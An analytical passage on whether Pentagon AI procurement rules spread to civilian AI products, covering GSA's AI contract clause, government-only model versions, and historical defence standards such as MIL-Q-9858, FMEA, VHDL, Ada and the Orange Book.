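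A developer is more likely to split its product as civilian use grows, because the cost of the check rises with use while the cost of a second version mostly does not. At 0.5 percent, the developer in the example would split its product once civilian computing passed $5 billion. A requirement with a mostly fixed cost, such as a better procedure for reviewing code, is more likely to remain in a shared product as use grows.

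The option to split also affects whether the developer accepts the requirement, because its total cost of complying includes only the cheaper of A and S. A cheap separate version makes developers more willing to agree to the military's terms, but it also keeps those terms out of civilian products.

### Bradford's conditions

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way companies apply European Union rules to their business elsewhere. In *The Brussels Effect* (2020) she sets out five conditions for it.

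The regulator needs a market that companies cannot afford to abandon. The Pentagon is such a market for weapons makers, but not for the leading AI developers. Anthropic, for example, gets less than 1 percent of its revenue from all government contracts combined. The regulator also needs the capacity to write and enforce rules, and the suspension of outside cybersecurity assessments shows that the Pentagon's record on this is mixed. Finally, the regulator must want strict rules. Congress has ordered strict protection for the most capable models, but the Pentagon has pushed developers to loosen their limits on use.

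Bradford's fourth condition is that the target of the rules cannot easily move away. European consumers mostly stay in Europe, so a company cannot avoid consumer rules by moving its headquarters. Capital is different, because investors can move it to a country with looser rules. A military buyer partly meets the condition, since a developer cannot avoid a contract term by relocating but can avoid it by giving up the sale.

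Finally, it must be impractical for the company to treat the regulated market separately, for legal, technical or economic reasons. Bradford calls this non-divisibility, and the inequality above expresses its economic form. A website may struggle to tell which visitors are European, but the military is much easier to separate because it signs its own contracts and often runs software on its own networks. A military buyer of AI therefore meets this condition only when its requirements concern something that all versions of a model share.

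### Which parts of an AI system can be divided

Developers build a model in stages, and some are much easier to duplicate than others.

| What the requirement concerns | Can the developer confine it to a military version? |
|---|---|
| Choice and screening of the main training data | Rarely, since it would have to train a second model from the start |
| Security of the original weights | Only in part, since a thief could take the civilian copy |
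| Development practice, such as recording changes | With difficulty, since the same engineers work on all versions |
| Fine-tuning (extra training that adapts a finished model) | Yes, but it must repeat the work for each new model |
| Hosting | Yes, on separate servers |
| System prompts and filters | Yes, usually at low cost |
| Permitted uses | Yes, by changing the contract |

The drafts of GSA's AI clause show how a requirement's wording can influence which stage of a model's development or deployment it affects. The June 2026 draft barred contractors from embedding partisan judgments through training data selection, fine-tuning, system prompts or other methods, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026). A developer could rewrite the system prompt for government users alone, but removing slanted material from its main training data would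 change the model for every customer.

The March draft treated refusals differently. It barred models from refusing requests because of a supplier's discretionary policies, but GSA added that this did not require retraining the model or altering its weights. A developer could have switched off some filters on the government's copy without civilian users noticing a difference.

A developer may keep one product even when splitting it would be technically easy. GSA's final clause calls for commercially reasonable means of human oversight, and a model that works in several steps must provide a summary of the steps it records. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* adds that officials must be able to retrieve an audit trail through a programming interface. Once the developer has built these features, it could hide them from civilian customers, but offering them to a hospital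 or bank costs little and may win business, which would make A negative.

### Government-only versions

Claude Gov, Anthropic's set of models for national security customers, is the best-documented example of a supplier keeping its defence and civilian products separate. Anthropic gave the department looser terms than it gave commercial customers, so it could do much of what the military wanted without changing the terms for a law firm or a school. Agencies that bought the commercial version got the civilian safeguards too, which is why staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had requests refused.

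Cloud hosts make separation cheaper. Amazon's GovCloud and Microsoft's Azure Government serve public agencies and their contractors separately from the companies' ordinary commercial clouds. Renting space there lowers S because a developer doesn't have to build its own government data centre. According to MeriTalk, GSA's final clause requires contractors to keep government data logically segregated from other customers' data. Software controls can do this on shared machines, so contractors don't need a separate building.

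These arrangements are good evidence that developers can keep hosting and terms of use separate for government and commercial versions. They are much weaker evidence that developers can separate training, since the two versions may share most of their development. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority in the D.C. Circuit's ruling counted Anthropic's training of Claude Gov against the company. Having a separate version therefore did not remove concerns about how Anthropic develops models, and a buyer with such concerns may ask for assurances about work that also affects civilian products.

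A contract can forbid a supplier from reusing government work in civilian products. According to Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026), GSA's final clause requires contractors to reserve custom versions of their AI for the government and, unless officials direct otherwise, to delete them and their fine-tuned weights when the contract ends. If an agency paid to fine-tune the aircraft maintenance tool's model so that it stopped inventing inspections, the developer could not simply sell the improved model to an airline.

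The supplier might still be able to reuse the method. The clause gives the government the rights to improvements derived from its data, but Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) describes an exception for "general capability gains" that do not incorporate, derive from or reveal that data. Engineers who learned from their own experiments how to reduce invented records could apply the lesson elsewhere, but the exception might not cover a lesson learned from the agency's maintenance files.

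### Did civilian agencies copy the Pentagon?

Rules can also spread when other buyers adopt them. This resembles Bradford's "de jure" Brussels effect, in which foreign governments pass laws modelled on European ones. Axios argued in March 2026 that the Pentagon's contract requirements can become de facto rules beyond military systems. The US General Services Administration (GSA) is a good place to look for other buyers adopting Pentagon rules, because it buys from the same developers. It added Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT to its catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts in August 2025, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use*.

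GSA proposed a term that matched the Pentagon's a week after the Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic expired. Its draft of 6 March 2026 would give the government a licence to use AI systems for "any lawful Government purpose". Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) gives the dispute as background to the draft. The timing suggests that GSA copied the Pentagon but does not prove it, because the draft cites an executive order and White House memos, not the Pentagon, and both agencies answer to the same president.

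The term could also have applied to purchases by state and local governments, which can buy AI through GSA's catalogue. The draft defined "Government" as any entity entitled to use GSA's purchasing services, so a city police department might have received the same broad licence as a federal agency.

This licence resembled the Pentagon's term. Companies objected to it, and in June, about three months after proposing it, GSA replaced it with a narrower one. Venable reports that the new licence was "strictly limited to the specific purposes and scope of work defined within the contract". Under that wording, an agency that bought a chatbot to draft letters could not use it to analyse phone records just because the law allowed it. GSA issued the final clause in September, and Legal 500 describes the licence in it only as a licence to use the model.

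GSA and the Pentagon have also diverged on "unbiased AI", although both started from the same executive order. GSA's final clause replaced most of the detailed principles with a duty to make "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity. Tillipman's reaction was "Hallelujah", and she said the changes reflected how unworkable the requirement was (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). Three weeks later, the Pentagon told its officials to put unbiased-AI terms into contracts.

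The separation is incomplete, because GSA can still ask for documents tied to the principles and test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that "ideological content" could mean very different things to different people. A developer that sells one model to both agencies may design it for the stricter buyer.

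GSA's clause also requires contractors to report security incidents within 72 hours and preserve the evidence for 90 days, as does the Pentagon's older cybersecurity clause, DFARS 252.204-7012. GSA may have borrowed these periods, but the match is only weak evidence of that, because 72 hours is also the European Union's deadline for reporting many personal data breaches.

GSA planned to add the final clause to its catalogue contracts from 6 November, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert by the law firm Wiley. The clause is a class deviation, so GSA can still rescind or rewrite it before completing a formal rule.

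### Other ways a rule can spread

A company-wide condition, such as the Section 889 ban on certain Chinese telecoms equipment, applies whether a supplier sells one product to both military and civilian customers or makes a separate version for each. A similar condition on AI could require a developer to protect the weights of all its models, including those it sells only to civilians. That wider reach would also give a developer with little defence revenue more reason to refuse the condition.

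Technical standards can spread a rule without any such compulsion. If a defence contract and a hospital contract both refer to the same standard, the developer can give both customers the same evidence. GSA's final clause uses a list of AI development tasks from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework to define which subcontractors it covers. *How State Governments Should Purchase AI* (Kim and Kesari, 2026) recommends that states base their contract terms on the same framework. However, NIST wrote the framework for organisations in general, so these are examples of government buyers using a general standard rather than of a defence rule reaching civilians.

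Assessors could also carry habits between sectors. A firm that inspects a developer's weight storage for the Pentagon might use the same checklist when a bank hires it. The GSA clause also allows reuse in the other direction, since contractors can use existing audit and certification materials to show that they checked their subcontractors. Reusing an assessment lowers the cost of compliance, but it changes a civilian product only if the assessor asks for something the company was not already doing.

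Prime contractors provide a firmer example when they demand CMMC Level 2 from subcontractors that do not need it. If a machine shop has one network and secures all of it to satisfy such a customer, it also protects its civilian customers' drawings. This can happen without anyone intending it, because one secure network is cheaper for the shop than two.

The same could happen with AI. Legal 500 advises contractors to add information-sharing duties to their supplier agreements where GSA's clause applies. An integrator that puts those duties into its standard agreement might use them for civilian projects too. But GSA has narrowed the clause. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the final version passes duties only to subcontractors that handle government data, after Nvidia's head of external affairs argued during the consultation that "obligations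 should follow the data, not the model's authorship". A developer whose model runs entirely on another company's servers, without access to the data, may therefore receive no duties.

### Does good practice spread?

*Procurement as AI Governance* (Ben Dor and Coglianese, 2021) argues that if procurement standards call for transparency and ethical AI, suppliers will have to adapt, and their actions "could also inspire a broader diffusion of best practices throughout the industry". Suppliers will almost certainly adapt if they want the contract and face real enforcement. The broader diffusion is a prediction about companies and products outside the contract, so it needs separate evidence.

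Contracts can spread a practice to civilian products only if governments ask for it, and Kim and Kesari found that American states seldom do. They classified 3,771 provisions in 215 AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah. Of these, 77 percent were standard boilerplate, 5.3 percent dealt with transparency, 3 percent with cybersecurity, and 2.4 percent with fairness and accountability. There were about 90 fairness and accountability provisions, or fewer than one for every two contracts.

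The same research offers some evidence that contract terms can spread, but among buyers rather than through suppliers. In a separate dataset of more than 600 state contracts, over four in five went through a shared purchasing platform, where one state negotiates terms that others can adopt. A good clause could reach dozens of governments this way, but so could a contract that doesn't require testing for bias. Contracts in that dataset lasted seven years on average.

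These are state contracts for civilian services, so they are not evidence of whether military requirements change commercial models. A better test would compare developers with and without defence contracts, before and after a requirement took effect. If those with contracts began screening the training data for all their models, and otherwise similar developers did not, that would be fairly good evidence of spillover. Researchers would also have to rule out other causes, such as a new law or demand from banks.

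Governments can also adopt practices from companies. Kim and Kesari propose a fact sheet for AI vendors that draws partly on an IBM research project. The White House's minimum documents for "unbiased AI" include model cards and acceptable use policies, which leading developers already published. When a buyer asks for something its suppliers already do, widespread compliance is weak evidence of the buyer's influence.

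The procurement scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells is more sceptical of using contracts to regulate. In his research on digital technology, he concluded that procurement is "not the right regulatory actor" and lacks the best tools for regulation by contract. His objection is broader, but it also applies to spillover into civilian products, because a requirement that the buyer cannot enforce in its own contract is unlikely to change products elsewhere.

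### What keeps defence rules contained

Secrecy prevents other customers from asking for the same safeguard. If the military finds on a classified network that a model fails in a particular way, a hospital that uses a similar model may never hear of it. Even the developer may not learn enough to fix the civilian version. GSA's March draft, for instance, treated the government's test questions and methods as government data and did not require officials to disclose them. The government has good reason to keep the questions secret, since a developer that knows them can train its model to pass, but a failing score alone would not tell the developer's engineers what to fix.

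If a rule is expensive or impossible to apply to ordinary users, the supplier has to find a way to confine it to government work. The contractors' association PSC (2026) told GSA that the agency's revised clause imposed compliance burdens and that its duties for developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were unworkable. Such a developer often cannot know who is running its model, let alone report those users' security incidents.

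Some contract terms would make no sense in a civilian product. A language model for lawyers has no target area to leave or attack to abort, so the drone requirements in Directive 3000.09 would not apply to it. Parts of such a requirement may still be useful elsewhere. For example, the method of testing whether operators can stop a drone in time could help a company test whether factory workers can stop a robot.

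Suppliers can also leave the government market. Ross Nodurft of the Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, told Will that parts of GSA's final clause could still make it harder for technology companies to enter the public-sector market. Trade associations have an interest in warning of departures, but GSA narrowed the clause substantially between March and September. A buyer that wants its rules to spread needs suppliers with large civilian businesses, and those suppliers often have the least to lose by leaving.

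### Weaker safeguards can spread too

The inequality applies whether or not a requirement improves safety. Suppose the military wants a model that refuses fewer requests. A developer can pay to fine-tune a separate version, or it can save that money by removing the refusals from its shared model. In the second case, A includes whatever the company loses when criminals misuse the model or cautious customers leave. For a large developer, those losses could easily exceed the cost of a separate version, so it has a commercial reason to limit the weaker safeguards to the military version.

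A small developer will probably sell everyone the military model if a defence contract provides most of its income and a second version would cost more than its few civilian customers bring in. Even a large developer might keep a minor safeguard in its civilian product, though many customers find it annoying.

A separate risk is that other agencies will copy defence terms, which can remove a supplier's limits without any change to the model. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation expressed "grave concerns" about GSA's March draft, including its broad licence, in its *Response to GSA Draft AI Procurement Clause* (2026). GSA changed that licence after a public consultation. The Pentagon negotiates much of its AI access in private agreements, so outsiders may have no similar chance to object before a term takes effect.

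Civilian customers may also learn later than the government that a shared model has become less safe. GSA's final clause requires contractors to tell the government within seven days about any change that materially decreases safety guardrails. A hospital using the same model has no right to that notice unless its own contract requires it.

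## What earlier defence rules did to civilian practice

The Pentagon imposed technical rules on its suppliers long before it bought AI, and the results can be used to test the conditions for spillover. Some of these rules spread to car factories and commercial chip design, while others were hardly used outside the defence industry. Historians can usually show that civilian firms adopted a practice after the Pentagon required it, but find it much harder to show that the firms would not have adopted it anyway.

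### Quality control and ISO 9000

After the Second World War, the Pentagon had many specifications for individual products and enforced them through detailed inspections. In 1959 it issued MIL-Q-9858, its first requirement for a whole quality system. According to Quality Digest, a trade magazine, officials hoped that evaluating contractors' procedures would let them inspect fewer products.

Each contractor had to design and document its own quality programme, which a government representative monitored. A firm that made aircraft valves, for example, might have to explain how it calibrated its gauges and what it did with faulty parts. The specification bound a supplier only if a contract, an order or an item specification cited it, according to Document Center's *MIL-Q-9858 Quality Program Requirements*.

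Civilian firms in many industries now use ISO 9000, a family of international standards based on the same idea, and many accounts treat it as a descendant of MIL-Q-9858. Conditions were good for military quality rules to spread to civilian work, because a factory that makes valves for air forces and airlines can use one quality system for both, and both customers need reliable valves.

But the same conditions make it hard to isolate the effect of the Pentagon's rule. Civilian buyers had their own reasons to want fewer faulty parts, and nobody can observe what they would have demanded without the military's example. If civilian quality standards did descend from the Pentagon's rule, that suggests the Pentagon influenced their form, but it is weak evidence that firms control quality because of the Pentagon.

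Civilian standards later influenced defence practice. The Pentagon deactivated MIL-Q-9858 in August 1995, more than a year ahead of schedule, and made ISO 9001 or 9002 the preferred system for its suppliers, according to Quality Digest's *International Standards*. It did not require suppliers to get an ISO certificate, as EverySpec's *MIL-Q-9858A (Amendment 3), Military Specification* (1995) shows.

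Prime contractors then imposed so many extra requirements on their suppliers that the aerospace industry wrote a common standard on top of ISO 9001, as *Aerospace Basic Quality System Standard* (1997) recounts. AS9100, the industry's present standard, omits some of the military content, including the provisions of MIL-Q-9858A that gave the government access to data for independent checks. The omission is unsurprising, since civilian customers have no use for a government's right to inspect.

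### Failure analysis in carmaking

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list the ways each part of a design could fail, work out what each failure would do, and deal with the worst ones first. In a common version, they score every failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiply the three scores.

Suppose engineers rate the risk that the aircraft maintenance tool will report made-up inspections, giving it 9 for severity, 4 for likelihood and 8 for difficulty of detection. The product is 288. If they add a program that checks each reported inspection against the database, the detection score might fall to 2 and the product to 72.

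The usual account is that the US military invented failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) in 1949, in a procedure called MIL-P-1629, and that carmakers later copied it. Barsalou (2024), in *75 Years of FMEAs*, accepts the 1949 date but finds that writers disagree about both the year and the organisation responsible. Some credit Ford with creating the method in 1977, although Ford and Toyota were both using it before then.

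DSI International (2017) relays a different account, in which formal methods arose in the early 1960s from the aerospace industry's need for safety and reliability. The engineering society SAE published a procedure in 1967, seven years before the Pentagon issued MIL-STD-1629 for ships. Ford published a manual in 1988. On this account, the military standard did a lot to establish the basic approach, even though it came after SAE's procedure.

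The causal evidence is therefore poor. Engineers from Ford's aerospace business, which worked for the Pentagon, could have carried the method over to cars, but that is a guess and would not explain Toyota's use of it.

FMEA's later spread within the car industry is easier to trace, and it owes more to the carmakers' own purchasing power. According to *Why SAE J1739?* (Carlson, McCullen and Miller, 1995), Chrysler, Ford and General Motors released a shared FMEA manual in 1993, and SAE's standard J1739 replaced it soon afterwards. The current edition, SAE International's *Potential Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)* (2026), requires a firm that wants to deviate from it to have a documented reason and its customer's agreement. Carmakers can therefore hold their suppliers to the method by contract, much as the Pentagon does with its own rules.

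The Pentagon cancelled its version, MIL-STD-1629A, in August 1998 without replacing it. An Army engineering group later adapted the industry's method for weapons programmes. It is unclear whether the military had invented the practice in the first place.

### A language for describing chips

The history of VHDL, a language for describing computer chips, is much better documented. In 1980 the Pentagon launched a programme to develop very fast chips for defence systems. Engineers could no longer specify such complex chips with drawings alone, and the companies involved had incompatible simulation languages. In July 1983 Intermetrics, IBM and Texas Instruments won a contract to develop a common one. *History of VHDL* puts the Pentagon's spending at $17 million for the language and $16 million for design tools.

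The Pentagon then required suppliers, under the military standard MIL-STD-454, to deliver a full VHDL description with every custom chip. Officials wanted to be able to document and simulate a chip so that they could move the design to another contractor if necessary, according to MSOE's *VHDL* (2023), a set of university lecture slides.

Civilian firms had little reason to care about moving military designs between contractors. VHDL became valuable to them because private companies wrote synthesis tools, which turn a VHDL description into a circuit. Engineers could then use the language to design chips as well as document them, a use the Pentagon had not asked for.

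The Pentagon also made VHDL easy to adopt. It published a baseline version two years before the formal standard so that toolmakers could start work, and it gave all rights in the language to the IEEE, a professional body for engineers. Doulos' *A Brief History of VHDL* says the department gave the rights away to encourage industry to accept and invest in the language. The IEEE issued its standard in December 1987, and commercial chip designers adopted VHDL widely.

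MCADCafe's *ASICs Chapter 10*, a textbook chapter, attributes VHDL's rapid acceptance "partly" to the Pentagon's requirement, which seems about right. The Pentagon's role in creating the language is beyond dispute, and its contractors had to learn VHDL to deliver their chips. But designers would probably have adopted a language like it anyway as chips grew more complex. The contract requirement also came with $33 million in public money and a free standard, and it is impossible to say how much it would have achieved without them.

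### Why Ada stayed in its niche

VHDL's designers based it on Ada, a programming language that the Pentagon had developed for its own software. The Pentagon required both languages, and industry engineers helped develop both, but Ada never became popular with civilian programmers.

Ada was meant to replace the many programming languages in the Pentagon's software. By a widely cited estimate, there were at least 450, including dialects, and often only the original developer could maintain a system. The Pentagon made Ada compulsory for new mission-critical software in 1983 and extended the rule to most of its software in 1987. Projects needed a waiver from senior officials to use another language.

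Many projects ignored the rule. The National Research Council's *Ada and Beyond* (1997) reports that about two-thirds of the weapon-system code in conventional languages was not in Ada, yet officials had granted only 31 waivers since 1992. Some of that code was older than the rule, but that cannot explain so large a gap. C, which the Pentagon had never approved, accounted for 22 percent of the mission-critical code in conventional languages. Some managers, however, chose Ada where it was a poor fit because they feared that requesting a waiver would reflect badly on them.

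On one estimate, Ada accounted for only about 2 percent of all computer applications in the United States. In a count of job advertisements in two newspapers, fewer than 3 percent of the references to languages and tools were to Ada, compared with more than 23 percent each for C and C++. The National Research Council gives several reasons:

- Early compilers, the programs that turn code into something a computer can run, were slow, unreliable and expensive.
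- Export controls and the Pentagon's focus on its own contractors made it hard for outsiders to get tools and training.
- Only 6 of the 53 leading American computer science programmes offered courses in Ada.
- Companies that had evaluated Ada in the mid-1980s and rejected it did not want to look again, even after it improved.

Some civilian developers did adopt Ada for commercial aviation and medical instruments, where a software failure can kill people. Their needs were similar to the military's, which suggests that Ada spread where it was useful and that the mandate did little to extend it further.

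On 29 April 1997 Emmett Paige, the assistant secretary responsible for the policy, ended the Ada mandate. *Use of the Ada Programming Language* (Paige, 1997) told officials to choose languages on engineering grounds and to consider Ada as one option. The Pentagon also decided to close the office that supported Ada, although the National Research Council had urged it to keep investing in the language. Route Fifty's *It's curtains for the Ada Joint Program Office* (1998) put the office's yearly budget at about $4 million.

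Two firms that sold Ada products had representatives on the council's committee, so its gloomy account of civilian demand is more credible, but its case for more investment is perhaps less so. The committee conceded that the available data could not establish how much a programming language affects a project's success. So we can't tell from the mandate's failure to spread Ada whether civilian software suffered as a result.

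Ada was harder for companies to adopt than VHDL, though the two languages had much in common. A chip company could satisfy the VHDL rule by delivering a description along with the chip, and toolmakers soon gave it a commercial reason to use the language anyway. A software company that adopted Ada had to retrain its programmers, buy costly compilers, and connect its code to commercial software whose makers mostly supported C first.

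### The Orange Book

In August 1983 the Pentagon published the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book. It is probably the closest historical parallel to a military security standard for commercial AI, because it applied to general-purpose products that companies sold mainly to civilians.

The Pentagon wanted users with different clearances to be able to share computers that held secrets. A research plan from the early 1970s assumed that the government would pay for the research and then ask suppliers to build secure systems. Lipner (2015), in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, finds it surprising that the plan did not discuss the commercial computer industry, for which the government was only one customer among many. By the end of the decade, the Pentagon had decided instead to publish criteria and have government evaluators grade the products that companies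 already sold.

The grades ran from D, for minimal protection, to A1. At class C2, users could decide who could see their files, and the computer kept records for auditors. From class B1 upwards, the computer also enforced security labels. A user with a Top Secret clearance could not pass a Top Secret file to a colleague without one, even deliberately. The Orange Book expected companies to start at C2, add labels, and then build far more secure systems. It also assumed that commercial customers would want the labels.

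Evaluation was slow and contentious. According to Lipner's figures, evaluators completed only two to four evaluations a year from 1984 to 1990. An early draft had named IBM's security product RACF as an example of class C2, but evaluators put it in C1. RACF did not ensure that new files were free of data left over from deleted ones, and IBM's engineers thought that doing so would slow the system down too much.

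Later disputes were often about what the criteria meant. The final version omitted the draft's examples of real products, so evaluators had to interpret the text without them. One evaluator defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant". Evaluators also demanded detailed design documents even for the lower classes. Companies hired extra staff or contractors to write these documents, mainly to satisfy the evaluators, and their own developers didn't use them.

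Weak demand was the bigger problem. Digital Equipment cancelled its highly secure system in 1990 because the market was too small. IBM built a class B2 version of the Xenix operating system and then gave it away to a security consultancy. Commercial customers did not want security labels. Even for military email, a Naval Research Laboratory experiment found that a system based on labels was almost unusable.

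A 1987 policy, known by the slogan "C2 by '92", required agencies handling national security information to use class C2 systems. Evaluations increased but did not peak until 1994, when there were 17. Of the 76 evaluations in Lipner's table for 1984 to 1998, only 15 were at B2 or above, and several were repeat evaluations of the same products.

Civilian practice changed at the lower end of the rating scale. Most vendors submitted their standard operating systems for C2 evaluation, so a bank got the same access controls as the Air Force without asking for them. Such controls are common today. Lipner leaves open whether vendors would have added them anyway. They might have, since any business where several people share a computer has some use for them.

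Lipner helped to review the Orange Book and later ran a security programme at Microsoft, so he saw the scheme from both sides but wasn't neutral. His overall view is negative, because he thinks the government was too small a customer to change how companies built their products, and that neither commercial nor government customers valued the specific changes it required.

Government evaluation outlived the criteria. The American scheme accepted only American companies, so other countries set up their own. Companies then had to go through two evaluations to sell in both markets. The international Common Criteria replaced these schemes around the end of the 1990s, and when Lipner wrote, 17 countries were evaluating products under them. But the evaluations seem to have done little good. Outside researchers had meanwhile shown that evaluated products withstood attacks no better than others, and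 in 2014 those running the American successor scheme concluded that broad evaluations of operating systems did not provide enough security to justify their cost.

### Perry's preference for civilian standards

By the early 1990s the Pentagon had more than 30,000 specifications that nobody else used, including a 700-page one for chocolate chip cookies, according to Government Executive's *Reforming the Standards* (1996). Defense Secretary William Perry thought such rules isolated defence companies from the rest of American business. The Los Angeles Times' *Perry Begins Overhaul of Defense Procurement* reported that he complained they raised costs and left weapons with older technology than new commercial products had.

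On 29 June 1994, Defense Secretary William Perry signed a memo, the Department of Defense's *Specifications & Standards* (1994), that reversed the usual order of preference. Officials buying a new system were to describe the performance they needed, for example that a radio must still work after a two-metre fall. If that was impractical, they were to use a non-government standard. They could use a military specification only "as a last resort, with an appropriate waiver".

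Perry's memo also limited how many layers of cited specifications were binding. A contract might cite a specification that cites ten others, each of which cites more. A supplier in production had to follow only the specifications in its contract and the documents they directly cited. Anything further down the chain became guidance unless the contract cited it too.

The Pentagon had been trying to cut its specifications for more than 20 years with only modest success, according to GAO's *Acquisition Reform* (1994). Perry's order had more effect, perhaps too much. Many officials read it as an instruction to scrap military standards altogether, and the Pentagon had to clear up the confusion with another memo confirming that Ada was still compulsory.

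Perry's order initially left most existing contracts alone, so factories were running several quality systems that did the same job. A follow-up memo, the Department of Defense's *Common Systems/ISO-9000/Expedited Block Changes*, calls this inefficient and orders officials to change existing contracts one whole facility at a time. The one-product-or-two inequality applies to a factory here, because keeping a separate military system costs money. Perry wanted suppliers to stop paying for one and passing on the cost. His solution was a common system, and the memos strongly favoured civilian standards as its basis.

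The reform weakened one route to spillover, because a supplier that follows a civilian standard for the Pentagon has nothing new to apply to its civilian products. It opened another by encouraging officials to work with industry associations on new standards. If the Pentagon gets a safety requirement into a standard that everyone uses, suppliers may apply it to all their products. But the Pentagon has to persuade the companies that will pay for it, and may get a weaker requirement than it could have written alone.

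CMMC, the supplier cybersecurity scheme, combines controls written by NIST, a civilian agency, with a certification designed by the Pentagon.

Perry made exceptions for military needs that have no civilian equivalent. Officials could keep a military specification if there was no acceptable alternative or if the alternatives were not cost-effective. He also let the director of naval nuclear propulsion keep deciding which standards applied to reactors on ships. An official who wants a strict rule for AI could cite these exceptions, but would still have to explain why a civilian standard isn't good enough.

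### Two studies that measured spillover

None of these histories has a control group. Two quantitative studies of government purchasing rules do, but one is about hiring and the other about green buildings, rather than defence technology.

In *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action*, Miller (2017) asks whether companies keep following a contract rule after it stops applying to them. Executive Order 11246 (1965) required larger federal contractors to make good-faith efforts to employ minorities in proportion to their share of the qualified local workforce. A company with at least 50 employees and a contract of $50,000 or more had to write a plan for every workplace, including those that did no government work.

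Miller used employers' reports to the government from 1978 to 2004. For much of the analysis, he compared 36,030 workplaces that became contractors during that period and later lost the status with workplaces that never had it. The two groups showed no sign of diverging before the contractors won their first contract. In the next five years, the black share of employees rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points more at the contractors than at the other workplaces. It rose by another 0.8 points in the five years after the rule stopped applying to them.

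These changes are small in absolute terms. The average workplace in this sample had about 170 employees, so 0.8 points is one or two people. Surprisingly, the growth continued after the obligation ended. Miller argues that companies had invested in better ways of assessing applicants and had no reason to stop using them. He also checked whether companies were instead preparing for their next contract, and found that those that later won one behaved no differently from the rest.

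The data do not rule out other explanations, such as managers changing their beliefs about black workers or employees preferring to work with colleagues of their own race. The reports also leave out many small employers, and about half of the workplaces in this sample were in retail.

A later study, *Is Affirmative Action in Employment Still Effective in the 21st Century?* (2022), followed Miller's approach with census data from 2000 to 2014 and found no change in hiring or employment shares for any minority group. The rule may have become less effective over time, or one of the studies may have missed something. Either way, Miller's result can't be generalised to all contractors.

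If the lasting effect of Executive Order 11246 on contractors carried over to AI, a developer that built a testing team for a defence contract might keep the team after the contract ended. The order's effect doesn't show that a contract's rules spread to products the contract doesn't cover, because the order already applied to the whole company.

*Government Green Procurement Spillovers* (Simcoe and Toffel, 2014) addresses that question more directly. Some Californian cities required their own new buildings to be green but left private developers free to build as they liked. The paper compares these cities with others of similar size, population and environmental attitudes that had no such rule. It measures how quickly private developers adopted LEED, a certification scheme run by a non-profit.

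Private developers adopted LEED faster in the cities with a purchasing rule, and more local architects and contractors qualified as LEED professionals. Adoption was also higher in neighbouring cities than in similar cities elsewhere. Simcoe and Toffel think the rules broke a deadlock in which developers were waiting for qualified architects and architects were waiting for clients.

To test this, they looked for changes that should directly affect only one side of the market. They used green-building rules in distant cities to isolate changes in the number of local professionals, and new construction to isolate changes in demand. More professionals led to more private LEED buildings, and more LEED buildings led to more professionals. A deadlock requires both effects, but finding them doesn't prove that there was one. The results fit less well with the idea that the rules worked by raising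 environmental awareness, since greener cities did not respond more strongly.

The study's main limitation is that its cities were matched rather than chosen at random. A city that adopts a green-building rule may differ from its match in unmeasured ways, such as having an unusually active local building trade.

Simcoe and Toffel warn against applying the result where the government buys only a small share, where buyers gain little directly, or where standards are already mature. Construction was nearly the opposite. Governments accounted for 26 percent of spending on maintenance and repair construction, private developers gained from energy savings and higher rents, and LEED was still new. The Pentagon's share of the market for general-purpose AI is tiny by comparison. But AI testing is at least as immature as LEED was, and a shortage of qualified testers could create a similar deadlock.

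### Comparing the cases

The table compares the defence cases on five conditions that should make spillover more likely. It lists the Orange Book's lower and higher classes separately because their results were so different. The entries are rough judgements, and those on cost are the least certain because comparable figures are lacking.

| Rule | Shared production | Civilian value | Cost to civilian firms | Public standard | Working assessment | Spread |
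|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIL-Q-9858 | Yes | High | Moderate | Yes, later ISO 9000 | Government monitoring | Wide |
| FMEA | Yes | High | Mostly staff time | Yes, from SAE | Mostly by customers | Wide |
| VHDL | Yes | High once synthesis tools existed | Fell as tools improved | Yes, from the IEEE | Simple check on delivery | Wide |
| Orange Book, class C2 | Yes, in standard products | Moderate | High for documents | Yes | Slow and disputed | Features now common |
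| Orange Book, B2 and above | Rarely | Low | High | Yes | Slow and disputed | Almost none |
| Ada | Partly | High only for critical systems | High at first | Yes | Projects evaded it | Small niche |

A practice's civilian value is the best guide to whether it spread. Public standards are a weaker guide, since Ada and the Orange Book were published standards too, though such standards do seem to have helped the practices that spread. Assessment is weaker still. The C2 features became common despite an evaluation process that companies resented, and carmakers spread FMEA without help from Pentagon inspectors. Miller's contractors also fit this pattern, since the government reviewed only about 1 percent of covered workplaces in 2004. Good assessment may still determine whether a practice works as intended.

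If a practice spreads mainly because civilians want it, they might have adopted it without the Pentagon. This makes it hardest to credit defence contracts for the practices that spread most widely. VHDL is a partial exception, because the Pentagon paid for something that competing companies might have been slow to agree on.

Judging a rule's civilian value by whether civilians adopted it also risks circular reasoning. VHDL is easy to call valuable now that civilians have used it for decades, but in 1983 the Orange Book expressed just as much confidence that businesses would want security labels. A useful test would have to rate each rule's civilian value before anyone knew the outcome, and nobody did that.

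The choice of cases may also mislead. People remember VHDL and FMEA because they spread, and they remember Ada and the Orange Book because the Pentagon promoted them heavily and experts later examined what went wrong. Few people study the history of ordinary specifications, such as the one for cookies. If 100 of the Pentagon's 30,000 specifications had changed civilian practice, there would be plenty of famous examples, but the success rate would be only 0.3 percent.

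The bias could also run the other way, because historians are unlikely to notice when a machine shop improves its record-keeping for a military customer and then does the same for its other customers. A fairer test would draw a few hundred specifications at random from the Pentagon's index as it stood before Perry's memo, and check how many of their requirements appeared in civilian standards or factories over the next 20 years.
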